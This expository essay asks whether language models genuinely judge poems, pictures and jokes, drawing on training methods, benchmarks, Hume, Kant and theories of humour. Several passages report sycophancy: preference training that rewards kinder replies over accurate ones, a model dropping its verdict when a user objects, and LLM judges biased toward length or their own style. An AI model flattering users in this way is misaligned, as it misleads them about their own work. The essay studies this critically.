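# Whether language models have real aesthetic or comic judgement, and how users come to defer to them

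## Judgements of taste and how a chatbot comes to give them

A judgement of taste, or aesthetic judgement, is a verdict on the merit of something, such as that a poem is clumsy, a building is beautiful or a film is moving. A comic judgement is a verdict on whether something is funny, which goes beyond recognising that someone meant it as a joke. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether such verdicts can be correct and who is qualified to give them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce such verdicts on request about any text a user supplies.

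A user might paste a twelve-line poem about his late father's garden into a chatbot and ask, "Is this good?" The reply might contain praise for the image of a rusting spade, a complaint that the middle stanza is slack, and the conclusion that the poem is strong.

A chatbot asked about a poem may judge it, or may only produce the sort of sentence that judges produce. Whether the user has reason to rely on the answer is a separate question. People sensibly dress by a thermometer, though it makes no judgement about the weather, and a friend with dreadful taste makes genuine judgements that nobody should follow. Deference means adopting another's verdict because they gave it, without checking it against one's own response. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, so a user who defers to a sycophantic model learns little about his poem.

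### What the reply can contain

The chatbot's answer can contain four kinds of statement, sometimes within one sentence. "The poem has three rhymed quatrains and returns at the end to the spade" is a description, which anyone can check against the text. "Most readers will find the last stanza moving" is a prediction, which a survey of readers could test. "I love the last line" is a report of liking, which is true only if the speaker does love the line, and people disagree about whether a chatbot can love anything. "It is a good poem, though the middle stanza is slack" is a verdict on the poem's merit, which neither a survey nor a fact about the speaker settles outright.

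People can fairly easily separate their own reaction to a work, or their prediction of how others will react, from their judgement of its quality. Someone can dislike a poem and grant that it is good, or cry at a greetings-card verse and know that it is bad. A comedian may be sure that a line will get a laugh and still think it a poor line. The difference is harder to see in a chatbot's reply, because the words "this is moving" may come from a system that has in effect estimated what people tend to say about similar poems.

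*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), a paper on models that judge posters, book covers and other design work, warns against treating engagement as a measure of quality. Training data and reward signals often follow clicks and shares, and outrage attracts many of both. The paper defines taste as the ability to tell good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fitness to the brief. That gives researchers something to measure, but somebody still has to write the rubric and decide that it captures merit.

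### Where the reply comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. That text includes criticism, reviews and jokes. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by topic and by format. Literature, which includes literary criticism but also linguistics and philosophy, made up 4.9% of the sample, or nearly ten billion tokens. Entertainment, which includes humour as well as film, music and celebrities, made up 8.1%. User reviews and creative writing made up about 1.9% each. These shares are approximate because small classifiers imitating a larger model did the sorting.

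How much of this material reaches a given model depends on choices that developers make for other reasons. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for their educational value, cut entertainment from 8.1% of the text to 1.6% and raised literature to 5.9%. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the topic mix that would score best on two standard question-answering tests, literature fell to 1.3%. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers' mixing procedure sharply raised the share of science and software within the web pages, which supplied 76.1% of the pretraining tokens. Academic documents supplied another 13.6%.

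A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. When prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name and then continued with fragments about state governors, a gambling law and the calendar. Given the poem about the garden, such a model might continue with another poem. It might also produce a verdict in the form of a comment from a poetry forum, but the comment could be harsh or gushing and could reflect anyone's taste.

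Post-training turns this into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, so that it responds in the form of an answer. Preference training follows. Human raters, or a model standing in for them, see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons:

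P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The probability that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

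As Lambert points out, only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score can therefore show that one reply is better than another but not that either is good, whereas the user with the poem asked for an absolute verdict. A more serious problem is that raters choose between two replies about a poem, and seldom between two poems. Training rewards the reply that people like to receive, which may be the more perceptive one or merely the kinder one, so it can encourage flattery.

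The formula also treats all disagreement alike. If seven raters in ten prefer reply A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points, whether the other three were careless or had different taste. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a paper on the economic value of machine-written text, likens this pooling to an industrial version of David Hume's standard of taste, the joint verdict of good critics. The comparison is generous, because Hume asked for practised critics free of prejudice, while *Artificial Aesthetics* only presumes that the raters are experts in their domain.

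For mathematics and programming, developers can add a training stage that rewards answers a program can check. A poem has no answer key, so the answer to a question like the user's probably depends more on raters' preferences.

The reply also depends on the character the model is trained to play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that models can adopt, describes post-training as producing a model adept at predicting what one character, the Assistant, might say. Developers can shape that character deliberately. *Open Character Training* (2025) sets out a public method for doing so, which its researchers used to train eleven personas into small open models. They wrote a "constitution" for each persona by hand, generated pairs of better and worse replies for preference training, and then fine-tuned the model on synthetic introspective text. Whether the reply about the garden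 poem opens with encouragement or with the slack stanza may therefore depend on what somebody wrote in a character description. A model can also drift away from its character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the Assistant persona while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and a man sharing an elegy for his father may be in a similar state.

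Language models also judge work when there is no user to please. Researchers and developers prompt these "LLM judges" to score or rank works, or other models' answers, usually because human raters are slow and expensive. Different judges can return very different verdicts, so a claim that "AI prefers" one text to another means little unless it names the model. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) took 100 posts by photographers and critiques from six models, paired each machine critique with a human one, and had LLM judges choose the more useful one without being told which was which. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, preferred the critiques by the two smallest models to the human ones in 73 to 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in 9 to 12%. The judges' choices were not arbitrary, since all four in the study agreed that the frontier models wrote better critiques than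 the two small ones.

### Measuring agreement with people

Most tests of a model's taste measure how well its judgements match people's. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the work that people preferred, so random guessing scores about 50%. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on 1,800 pairs of texts, mostly creative writing, in English and Chinese. A reward model is counted as right when it gives the higher score to the text that annotators favoured, and an LLM judge when it names that text.

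When people and the model have each ranked a whole set of works, researchers use rank correlation instead. It runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose readers rank five poems, and a model produces the same ranking except that it swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four poems are then one place out, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is calculated from the squares of those displacements, is 0.8. The five poems form ten pairs, and the model has eight of them in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence, because a pairwise accuracy of 50% corresponds to a correlation of roughly zero.

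Neither figure means much without the agreement ceiling, which is how often one human judge matches other humans. Suppose a researcher shows 100 pairs of poems to a panel and records which poem the majority prefers in each pair. A reader from outside the panel matches the majority on 70 pairs, and a model matches it on 60. Since even the human reader falls short of 100, the model's score should be compared with 70. Guessing would match about 50 pairs, so the reader is 20 points above chance and the model is 10. The model therefore covers (60 − 50) / (70 − 50), or half, of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

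That "half" is imprecise. With only 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score of 60 is almost ten points either way, a range that runs from chance nearly to the ceiling. With 1,200 pairs, the size of the English set that Ying and colleagues built, the margin is about three points.

The ceiling depends on how researchers compute it and which pairs they use. The reader in the example has to come from outside the panel, because a panel member's own vote counts towards the majority. Three panellists who voted by coin toss would each match the panel's majority 75% of the time. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. Discarding close calls leaves pairs on which people agree more readily, and a result on those pairs may not carry over to two middling poems.

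A model can also exceed the ceiling, because individual readers have quirks and a model fitted to many people's choices may match the majority more often than any single reader does. That would make it an excellent predictor of readers' choices, but it would leave open whether the model had judged the poems.

A score of 60 also does not show how the model reached its answers. Suppose the panel happened to prefer the longer poem in 60 of the 100 pairs. A program that counted lines and picked the longer poem would also score 60, without needing to parse the language. A model could get the same score by recognising some of the poems and judging them by their reputations, or by weighing imagery and rhythm as a careful critic does.

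Shortcuts of this kind do occur. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through preference training, and tested them at each stage as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, by 7 to 9% per token in one family and 24 to 25% in the other. As judges, the models shifted towards predictable writing by an estimated less than one percentage point in every case, but a story's length and the order in which the two stories appeared came to influence their judgements more. These models have seven billion parameters, far fewer than those behind the leading chatbots, and the result may not hold for larger ones. On a test where people also favour the longer story, a judge that favours length would gain accuracy. Using pairs of equal length, and showing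 each pair in both orders, would remove that advantage.

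## What a machine's aesthetic judgement would need to be genuine

A program that always picks the longer of two poems has no opinion about poems, however often its choices match those of readers. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks. David Hume described the skills and habits of a good critic, Immanuel Kant insisted on a feeling of pleasure, and more recent writers have asked whether the judge must have experienced the work first-hand. Nearly all of them were writing about human judges, so applying their accounts to a language model needs to be justified.

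### Hume's true critic

Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two common-sense views that conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's response can be wrong. The other is that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume accepts that beauty is a sentiment, but argues that certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce it, and that the rules of art are observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. Some people are better equipped than others to feel what a work is fitted to make them feel. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of these people, who have strong sense, delicacy, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice.

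One argument circulating online holds that a language model comes closer to this ideal than any person. It has processed more literature and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime, can compare a new poem with many others, and has no friendships with poets to bias it. It may feel nothing, but its training data record what generations of readers admired, and on this view a critic's own feelings matter only as a guide to that shared response. *Artificial Aesthetics* likens preference training to pooling Hume's true judges, and predicts that if the training has captured a universal standard, people should reach a consensus about the text the trained model writes.

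The case for a model's aesthetic judgement is strongest on two of Hume's requirements for a good critic, practice and comparison. Hume thought that a newcomer to an art has only a confused feeling about its works, and that experience makes the feeling exact. He also thought that praise means little from someone who has seen nothing better, since even a crude painting has some lustre of colour. A model has been trained on many good and bad poems, along with critics' rankings of them. But practice refines a feeling in Hume's critic, whereas pretraining refines a model's predictions about text.

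Strong sense is the ability to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose, such as persuasion in oratory or instruction in history. Current chatbots can usually explain what an elegy is for and where a stanza stops serving that purpose. Hume treats this mark as a matter of reasoning, so nothing in it seems beyond a machine in principle.

Delicacy is harder. Hume explains it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A delicate taste picks out small ingredients in a mixture. Machines can do some of this well. Jiang (2025) says in *Can the AI criticize artwork?* that AI already surpasses critics at recognising the same hands or faces across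 an artist's works and at assessing pitch and rhythm in music.

But Hume also denies delicacy to anyone whom the small qualities do not affect "with a sensible delight or uneasiness". A laboratory instrument could detect traces of iron in the wine without feeling either. If a model detects that the poem about the garden uses "rusting" twice and rates the poem lower, as a practised reader would, it has the discrimination that Hume wanted. Whether it also has delicacy depends on whether delight and uneasiness are essential to delicacy or are only the means by which human critics notice small qualities.

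Readers also can't check a judgement of a poem by emptying a cask and finding a key. Hume's substitute for the key is an accepted principle of art, drawn from works that people already admire, but a principle is much easier to dispute than a key. The language of criticism makes checking harder still. Hume observes that everyone who speaks English applauds elegance and simplicity, because the words themselves carry praise, and that critics disagree only when they come to particular works. A model trained on reviews will have learned such words of praise thoroughly, so calling the garden poem "restrained" shows that it knows the vocabulary. Its claims about particular lines are better evidence that it can discern the poem's qualities.

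For Hume, freedom from prejudice requires a critic to take up the point of view that the work assumes, as well as to set aside grudges. Someone judging an ancient speech, for example, must imagine himself among its original audience. This is difficult, and Hume himself dismissed the Koran in the same essay as a "wild and absurd performance". A model seems to have an advantage in avoiding grudges, since it has no rivals and no career. But pooling the choices of many raters does not produce the shift of viewpoint, because it cancels the quirks of individuals and leaves whatever prejudices most of them share.

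Hume also requires the critic to set aside friendship with the author. A chatbot that has learned to please its users is in the position of the author's friend whenever a user submits his own poem. Models may even favour writing that resembles their own. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Claude Opus 5 preferred the machine's photography critique to the human one in 51.3% of the 600 pairs, while GPT-4o did so in 88.7%. Developers have trained many open models on GPT-4o's outputs, so GPT-4o may have been rewarding a style like its own. Some of the preference for machine critiques may have been deserved, because all four judges preferred those by the two strongest models, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, to the human ones in most pairs. Still, a gap of 37 points between two judges is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models reach anything like a joint verdict.

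How much these shortcomings matter depends on how Hume is read, and his terminology invites conflicting readings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. On one reading, good critics detect qualities that exist independently of them, as the tasters detected the key. A machine that detected the same qualities would then be a good instrument of taste, however it worked inside. On the other reading, which the philosophers Stanley Cavell and Paul Guyer have defended, the critics' verdicts help to create the standard of taste. A machine could match those verdicts perfectly and still contribute nothing to the standard.

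### Kant and the pleasure that a judge must feel

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), Kant argued that a judgement of taste rests on the judge's own pleasure and cannot be proved from rules, yet the judge demands everyone's agreement. Someone who says "This rose is beautiful" is judging one object, but means the judgement to hold for every person who judges it, whereas "All the roses in this garden are red" covers every object of a certain kind.

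Kant explains this reach by the kind of pleasure involved. It comes from a free play between imagination and understanding, which all human beings have. It is also disinterested, meaning that it does not depend on wanting the object or caring whether it exists. A judge whose pleasure has no private motive can expect others to share it. The son who wrote the poem about his father's garden is badly placed to judge it, because he cares a great deal that it exists. A chatbot has no such attachment, but Kant also requires pleasure, and a system that feels none has nothing on which to base the judgement. Scoring the poem against a rubric, with points for imagery and rhythm, would not help, because it would replace the pleasure with the kind of rule that Kant rejects.

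*On the Subjective, Beauty and Artificial Intelligence* (Berger, 2022) draws on Kant to argue that machines cannot judge beauty. Kant defines pleasure by what it does, as a state that tends to keep itself going, and a machine might have such a state, but Berger replies that Kant himself called such explanations inadequate and wrote that pleasure is "felt, not understood". She adds that Kant builds his theory of beauty on the claim that the pleasure is disinterested, yet never argues for that claim. He seems to expect readers to recognise it from experience, which makes sense only if disinterested pleasure feels a certain way. On this reading, beauty consists in a particular feeling, so only a creature that can feel can grasp it. Berger concludes that AI cannot grasp beauty because it cannot feel, even with recent progress in affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion).

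The argument is weak where it assumes that no AI can feel, because that is a claim about consciousness, which Kant's aesthetics cannot establish. But a machine with feelings would still face another obstacle. Kant restricted beauty to beings who are both rational and animal, with senses as well as understanding, and expressly excluded pure spirits.

The other weak point is the account of pleasure. Guyer, whom Berger is answering, reads Kant as saying that pleasure is simply the disposition to remain in one's present state, with no special feeling common to all pleasures. If he is right, a machine might qualify by having states with the right effects. Some theorists have looked for such a functional equivalent. In *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics*, beim Graben (2024) compares the harmony of imagination and understanding to a generative adversarial network, a pair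 of neural networks in which one produces material and the other is trained to distinguish it from real examples. He offers this as an analogy, and developers do not usually build chatbots that way, but it shows what a Kantian who accepted Guyer's reading could look for in a machine.

Other philosophers hold that a judgement's authority doesn't depend on the judge's feelings. In *Legislating Taste*, Walden (2023) imagines having a long conversation about *The Marriage of Figaro* with someone whose remarks are consistently perceptive, then learning that this person lacks a certain layer of neural tissue or responds to music through quite different mental processes. Walden would be puzzled, but he argues that the person's opinions would keep their force. On his view, they have earned a hearing by conversing competently and would lose it only by talking nonsense. If the same reasoning applies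 to a perceptive chatbot, lacking a human mind doesn't automatically disqualify it.

Walden's own theory still has requirements that a chatbot may not meet. He holds that calling something beautiful means proposing that everyone agree to count the state it produces under favourable conditions as an aesthetic experience. The proposal must come from someone's experience of the work, and it must be sincere, because without sincere judgements a community would have "just echoes of echoes". A model that has learned taste from other people's reviews could be accused of producing only such echoes. Walden adds that nobody should change an aesthetic opinion merely to reach agreement, which is what a sycophantic model does when its user objects.

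Walden relaxes Kant's demand that aesthetic judgement involve pleasure. Most philosophers now accept that a work can be aesthetically good without being likely to please anyone, and he credits the avant-garde with loosening the connection. An account that drops pleasure will probably require some other experience instead, so the question of whether a machine can have the required experience would remain.

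Walden also borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between evidence and demands, which suits chatbots well. When someone shouts "get off my foot", a bystander can treat the shout as evidence of pain. The person standing on the foot should also treat it as a demand that the foot's owner has the authority to make. A chatbot's verdict could be evidence, for instance that readers are likely to find a poem's last stanza moving, without being a demand on anyone's taste.

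A judgement can also get some of its authority from the reasons given for it. Hume says we can answer a bad critic who insists on his own feeling by stating a principle of art, illustrating it with works the critic enjoys, and showing that it applies to the work whose merits he missed. The critic then has to admit that the fault is his. A chatbot could argue in this way that a poem's middle stanza is slack, and the user could check each step against the poem. The only feeling the argument depends on is the user's own enjoyment of the works used as examples. A model could therefore help someone reach a genuine judgement without making one itself.

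### Whether the judge has to meet the work

The acquaintance principle holds that a proper aesthetic judgement requires first-hand experience of the thing judged. The philosopher Richard Wollheim's classic statement of it already allowed exceptions, and its defenders have since added more. Sauchelli (*In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, 2023) accepts that an adequate surrogate can stand in for the original, as a photograph does when someone judges the look of a building. He also requires the experience to be in the right format. Someone who taps on a painting while blindfolded has in a sense experienced it, but cannot judge its visual qualities.

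Sauchelli distinguishes experiencing an object from experiencing a property. Someone who has studied the twisting bodies in Titian's *Diana and Actaeon* has a reasonable sense of how he balances a composition, and so knows something about the balance of the companion piece, *Diana and Callisto*, before seeing it.

Critics of the principle often cite conceptual art, because people seem able to judge Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as sculpture, from a description. Sauchelli answers that a description can tell someone that *Fountain* is a seminal work, which is a claim about its place in the history of art. That does not mean the person can judge how it looks. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's remarks about famous works. Good sources are enough for it to say that a poem changed English verse, but not to judge that the poem's last line is beautiful.

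A language model has better access to a poem than to almost any other work of art. When a user pastes in a poem, the model receives the work itself, and philosophers in this debate generally allow that people can be acquainted with literary works even though reading is not purely sensory. The model's access may still be partial. A text model takes in tokens, so it can infer that two words rhyme without hearing them, and Sauchelli's definition of first-hand experience excludes inference. On his account, the model could be acquainted with the poem as an object but not with the sound of its lines.

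When a user describes a painting in words, the model does not even have access to the painting itself. The philosopher Paisley Livingston, whose definition of a surrogate Sauchelli adopts, holds that language cannot fully capture how an unusual painting or piece of music displays its merits. A model that accepts images receives something closer to Sauchelli's photograph. To judge a meal, a model has only the menu, the recipe and what other diners wrote.

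Access to the work does not settle whether the model experiences it. Sauchelli characterises first-hand experience mainly by contrast with inference and other people's testimony. A model judging a famous sonnet may do little more than repeat what critics have said about it, which it cannot do with the unpublished garden poem. This is a reason to test models on new work, but such tests leave open whether processing a text is any kind of experience, so the Kantian objection returns.

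Sauchelli argues in *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* that people normally acquire fine-grained aesthetic concepts only through direct experience. Someone without these concepts may know that a painting is good but not understand why. A model learned the word "garish" from sentences in which people used it. If Sauchelli is right, giving the model the work itself would not make up for a concept it never properly acquired.

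Meskin and Robson (2015), in *Taste and Acquaintance*, reject the principle that aesthetic judgement requires first-hand acquaintance. Earlier philosophers assumed that people must taste a dish to know how it tastes, and reasoned by analogy that they must see a painting to judge it. Meskin and Robson accept the analogy but argue that people can learn how food tastes in many ways without tasting it, and that neither kind of judgement depends on first-hand experience. For example, an experienced cook who reads a recipe with four spoonfuls of salt in a small pan of soup can tell that the soup will be too salty.

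Their argument removes one objection to a machine's verdict on a described painting or meal, but the example of the cook shows its limits. The cook can judge this soup without trying it, but has tasted salt in other dishes, so the example does not show that a system which has never tasted anything can judge soup. Whether such a system can do so depends on whether a very large number of reports can replace all experience of tasting. The acquaintance debate has mostly concerned people, who have some experience to draw on.

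### From agreement to feeling

These accounts suggest four standards for a genuine judgement, each requiring more of the judge's inner workings than the last. The first requires only that the machine's verdicts agree with human ones, which pairwise accuracy and rank correlation measure directly. It matters whose verdicts are used, because Hume's standard comes from rare and practised critics, while most datasets record the preferences of ordinary raters.

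A stricter standard requires the verdict to respond to the features that make the work good or bad. Researchers can test this too, by altering one feature at a time and checking whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

*AesCanvas* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess pictures, shows why a good score is not enough. It asked models whether pictures suited particular cultural contexts, and tested whether their answers followed the visual details that carry the cultural meaning. The two specialist aesthetic models tested adjusted their answers less than every general-purpose model did, and one of them, ArtQuant, hardly adjusted at all. Yet specialist training had significantly raised ArtQuant's score on such questions above that of the model it was built from. ArtQuant had become better at giving the expected answer, with almost no sign that it used the evidence the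 answer should depend on. The test covered only two specialist models and one kind of question, and the results may be different for poems.

A third standard is that the judge have a stable standpoint of its own, since it might respond to the right features and still have no taste of its own. Hume allowed that good critics differ blamelessly with age and temperament, so that a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, goes further and argues that character and autobiography are so bound up with appreciation that people are unlikely to know how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work. It is doubtful that a language model has such a standpoint. Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues on Kantian grounds that a model does unify its representations, but that this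 unity belongs to a structure and not to a self.

Researchers can test whether a model's aesthetic judgements are stable, even if they cannot test whether it has a self. They can ask it to rank the same ten poems on different days, varying the wording of the request and the order of the poems, and see whether the ranking holds. They can also challenge the ranking, sometimes with a good argument and sometimes only by expressing displeasure. A judge with a standpoint should change its ranking more often in response to the argument. Passing these tests would not prove that the standpoint was the model's own, because a program that always picks the longer poem would also be consistent, and a developer may have written the model's preferences into a description of its character.

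Feeling is the most demanding standard, and there is no accepted test for it. A chatbot's statement that a poem moved it is poor evidence, since a system trained on human responses to poetry would produce such statements whether or not it felt anything. Guyer's reading of Kant would make testing easier, because researchers could look for a tendency to remain in a state. Anyone who sides with Berger will reply that this tendency is the wrong thing to look for. Testing whether a machine is amused by a joke is similarly difficult.

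These criteria don't rank judges by reliability. A user deciding whether to cut a poem's middle stanza gets more help from a system whose judgements match those of good readers and respond to the poem's actual lines. Feeling matters when the user wants to know whether the poem has affected another mind.

The wording of a reply cannot settle whether the judgement behind it is genuine, partly because of how people read. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people bring to a machine's output the habits they learned from looking at art. Museum visitors treat a painting as a trace of the circumstances in which someone made it and as an expression of something permanent about being human. They feel entitled to find more in it than the painter intended, and may still find meaning in a choice of colour after the painter has called it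 an accident. A user who applies these habits to a model's comment that "the middle stanza is slack" will imagine a reader whose attention drifted, though there may have been no such reader.

The same habits can lead people to dismiss a machine too quickly. Hullman and colleagues discuss Douglas Hofstadter's 2023 response to a first-person account, written by GPT-4, of why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found the account vague and wrong about his reasons, and he could check it against his own memory. But he also objected to it simply for being artificial. Hullman and colleagues see in that reaction a wider tendency to define the human as whatever the algorithm lacks. Their essay is an interpretation of culture, not an experiment, and it concerns the models of 2023. Its warning also applies to a chatbot's verdict on a poem, because a reader who assumes that the machine must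 lack whatever he is looking for will learn nothing by examining what it wrote.

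## Whether a joke can be judged without amusement

Few people would object if someone called a poem good without having felt much on reading it. Calling a joke funny without being amused seems stranger, because a joke is meant to amuse. *Why we laugh* (Bownds, 2011), a blog post on a theory of humour, quotes the pun "I wondered why the Frisbee was getting bigger, and then it hit me." A chatbot asked about this pun may reply that it is funny because "hit me" has two meanings. Whether that reply is a comic judgement depends partly on what funniness is.

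### Three theories of humour

According to the superiority theory, people laugh because they suddenly feel superior to someone else or to their own earlier selves. Thomas Hobbes called this feeling "sudden glory". On this theory, someone who laughs at the Frisbee pun would be laughing at a man too slow to duck, or at himself for misreading the sentence. A judge with no sense of its own standing could not feel this superiority, though it could still identify the target of the joke.

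The superiority theory fits puns badly. Francis Hutcheson objected in the eighteenth century that people laugh at odd turns of phrase without comparing themselves with anyone, and that a gentleman who sees beggars from his coach feels better off but not amused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* also describes an experiment by Lambert Deckers, in which people lifted a series of weights that looked identical. When one was much heavier or lighter than the others, most people laughed, apparently without feeling superior to anyone.

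According to the relief theory, laughter releases nervous energy that a person has built up and no longer needs. The Frisbee pun would have to create some tension, perhaps a brief concern for the man's face, and then make it unnecessary. A judge with no such energy would have nothing to release, so this theory is the least compatible with a machine judging jokes. It also has the fewest defenders. Sigmund Freud thought that jokes free the energy people use to repress hostile and sexual feelings, but Hans Eysenck found that the people who most enjoy aggressive and sexual humour are those who express such feelings.

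Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, revived part of Freud's idea in 1981. *Amusement and Beyond* (Steinert, 2017) explains that Minsky supposed the mind builds censors against faulty reasoning and that amusement comes from slipping past them. The censors learn, which would explain why a joke gets weaker with repetition. A machine could in principle have such censors.

Most philosophers and psychologists now favour some version of the incongruity theory, which holds that humour comes from violating people's mental patterns and expectations. In the Frisbee joke, the listener expects an idea to hit the man, but the Frisbee hits him instead. Some psychologists add that the pleasure lies in resolving the incongruity, here by noticing the double meaning. This theory is the most favourable to a judge that doesn't laugh, since such a judge can find a clash of meanings without enjoying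 it.

But a clash of meanings or expectations doesn't by itself make something funny. Greengross and Mankoff (2012) point out in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, a book review, that coming home to a burnt-down house also violates expectations. The philosopher Michael Clark therefore requires that the person enjoy the incongruity, at least partly for its own sake. Even that may be too loose, because when Oedipus vows to punish a killer who is in fact himself, an audience can enjoy the incongruity without finding it funny. A judge that looks only for incongruity would have trouble telling comedy from disaster or tragedy.

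Kant based judgements of beauty on a free play of the mind, but he thought the pleasure of a joke was bodily. In his view, a joke builds up an expectation and then turns it into nothing, which doesn't satisfy the understanding. But the sudden shift of thought jostles the intestines and diaphragm, which people enjoy. On this account, a chatbot can't feel the pleasure of a joke because it has no body.

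### Detecting, explaining, predicting and being amused

A judge of jokes might have any of four abilities. Detecting the Frisbee pun means recognising that the sentence is meant to amuse. Explaining it means saying how the first half leads the listener to expect an idea rather than a blow. Predicting its effect means estimating who will laugh. A ten-year-old hearing it for the first time may well laugh, but a professional comedian probably won't. Being amused means feeling the pleasant state, whether or not the judge laughs.

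People can recognise a joke, explain it or be amused by it without being able to do all three. A tourist watching a foreign comedian may detect the jokes from their timing but be unable to explain any of them. People are often amused and can't say why, as Steinert notes. *Laughing with machines* (Hietalahti, 2021) discusses Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who can define a joke precisely but does not get jokes.

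Models may have similarly uneven abilities. Elson (2025), in *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, writes that they usually explain simple puns plausibly but regularly fail when a joke depends on ambiguity or knowledge of the world. The article is a magazine piece that cites no test for this and does not compare particular models. Elson also holds that models reproduce patterns that enough people have found funny, without any insight into them. He grants that people too can learn what is funny from patterns without understanding why, so the contrast between models and people is less sharp than it sounds.

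When people judge something funny, they mean more than that it is a joke. They aren't claiming to be able to explain it, since someone can explain a pun perfectly and still think it feeble. Predicting laughter is closer to judging something funny, but a comedian can expect a laugh from a line he thinks poor without contradicting himself. The judgement isn't simply a report of amusement either, because people call a joke funny even when they have heard it too often to enjoy it.

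"This is funny" most plausibly means that the joke merits amusement. The dispute is then over whether anyone can tell that a joke merits amusement without being amused by it.

### The case for second-hand verdicts

One argument that nobody can judge a joke without amusement starts from the nature of emotions. Many philosophers think that each type of emotion presents things as having a particular kind of value or disvalue, called its formal object. People fear snakes, sharks and exams, and fear presents them all as dangerous. Steinert argues that amusement is an emotion of this sort. It is about something, it has a recognisable feel, and it can be out of place, as fear of a tiny dog is. Amusement doesn't prompt a particular action the way fear prompts flight, but Steinert replies that many positive emotions don't either.

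The funny is the natural candidate for amusement's formal object. The philosopher Mikko Salmela has proposed it, though Steinert observes that he does not argue for it. If the proposal is right, someone amused by the Frisbee pun is directly aware of its funniness, as a frightened person is aware of danger. If amusement is also the only direct way of noticing funniness, anyone who calls the pun funny without being amused must have inferred it from signs or taken somebody's word for it. This conclusion goes further than Steinert does.

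A person can judge that something is dangerous without feeling fear. A vet, for example, can tell for herself that a dog is dangerous from its record of bites. Someone who thinks that judging a joke requires amusement can reply that danger can be defined without mentioning fear, since a dangerous thing is one that is likely to do harm. If funniness could be defined without mentioning amusement, a machine could look for whatever the definition specified.

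Steinert rejects the view, held by several philosophers, that incongruity is the formal object of amusement, because incongruity is not a value. Calling a man cowardly finds fault with him, whereas two things can be incongruous without this being good or bad. So a correct description of the Frisbee pun's double meaning leaves open whether the pun is funny. Steinert does allow that funniness may rest on incongruity, among other ordinary features. A model could learn which features tend to go with funniness and infer from them that a joke is funny, but a defender of the argument would still call that verdict second-hand.

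### The tired comedy editor

The comparison with fear also supports the opposite view. If amusement can be misplaced, whether a joke deserves it must depend on something other than the amusement itself. Someone who isn't amused by a joke may ask a friend what is funny about it, and expect the friend to point to something in the joke. In the Frisbee pun, a judge can notice without being amused that the ambiguous word comes almost at the end, after "getting bigger" has given the listener enough to foresee the blow. The judge can also see that the ending would not have been a surprise if the sentence had begun "I saw the Frisbee flying at my head".

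A comedy editor who has read two hundred jokes in a morning may judge them without being amused. She keeps the Frisbee pun and cuts the one after it without laughing at either, yet her writers have good reason to trust her. She may cut a line that she knows would get a laugh, so she is doing more than predicting laughs. Robert Mankoff was cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* when he and Greengross wrote their review, and they think a theory of humour should explain, among other things, why people find something funny but do not laugh.

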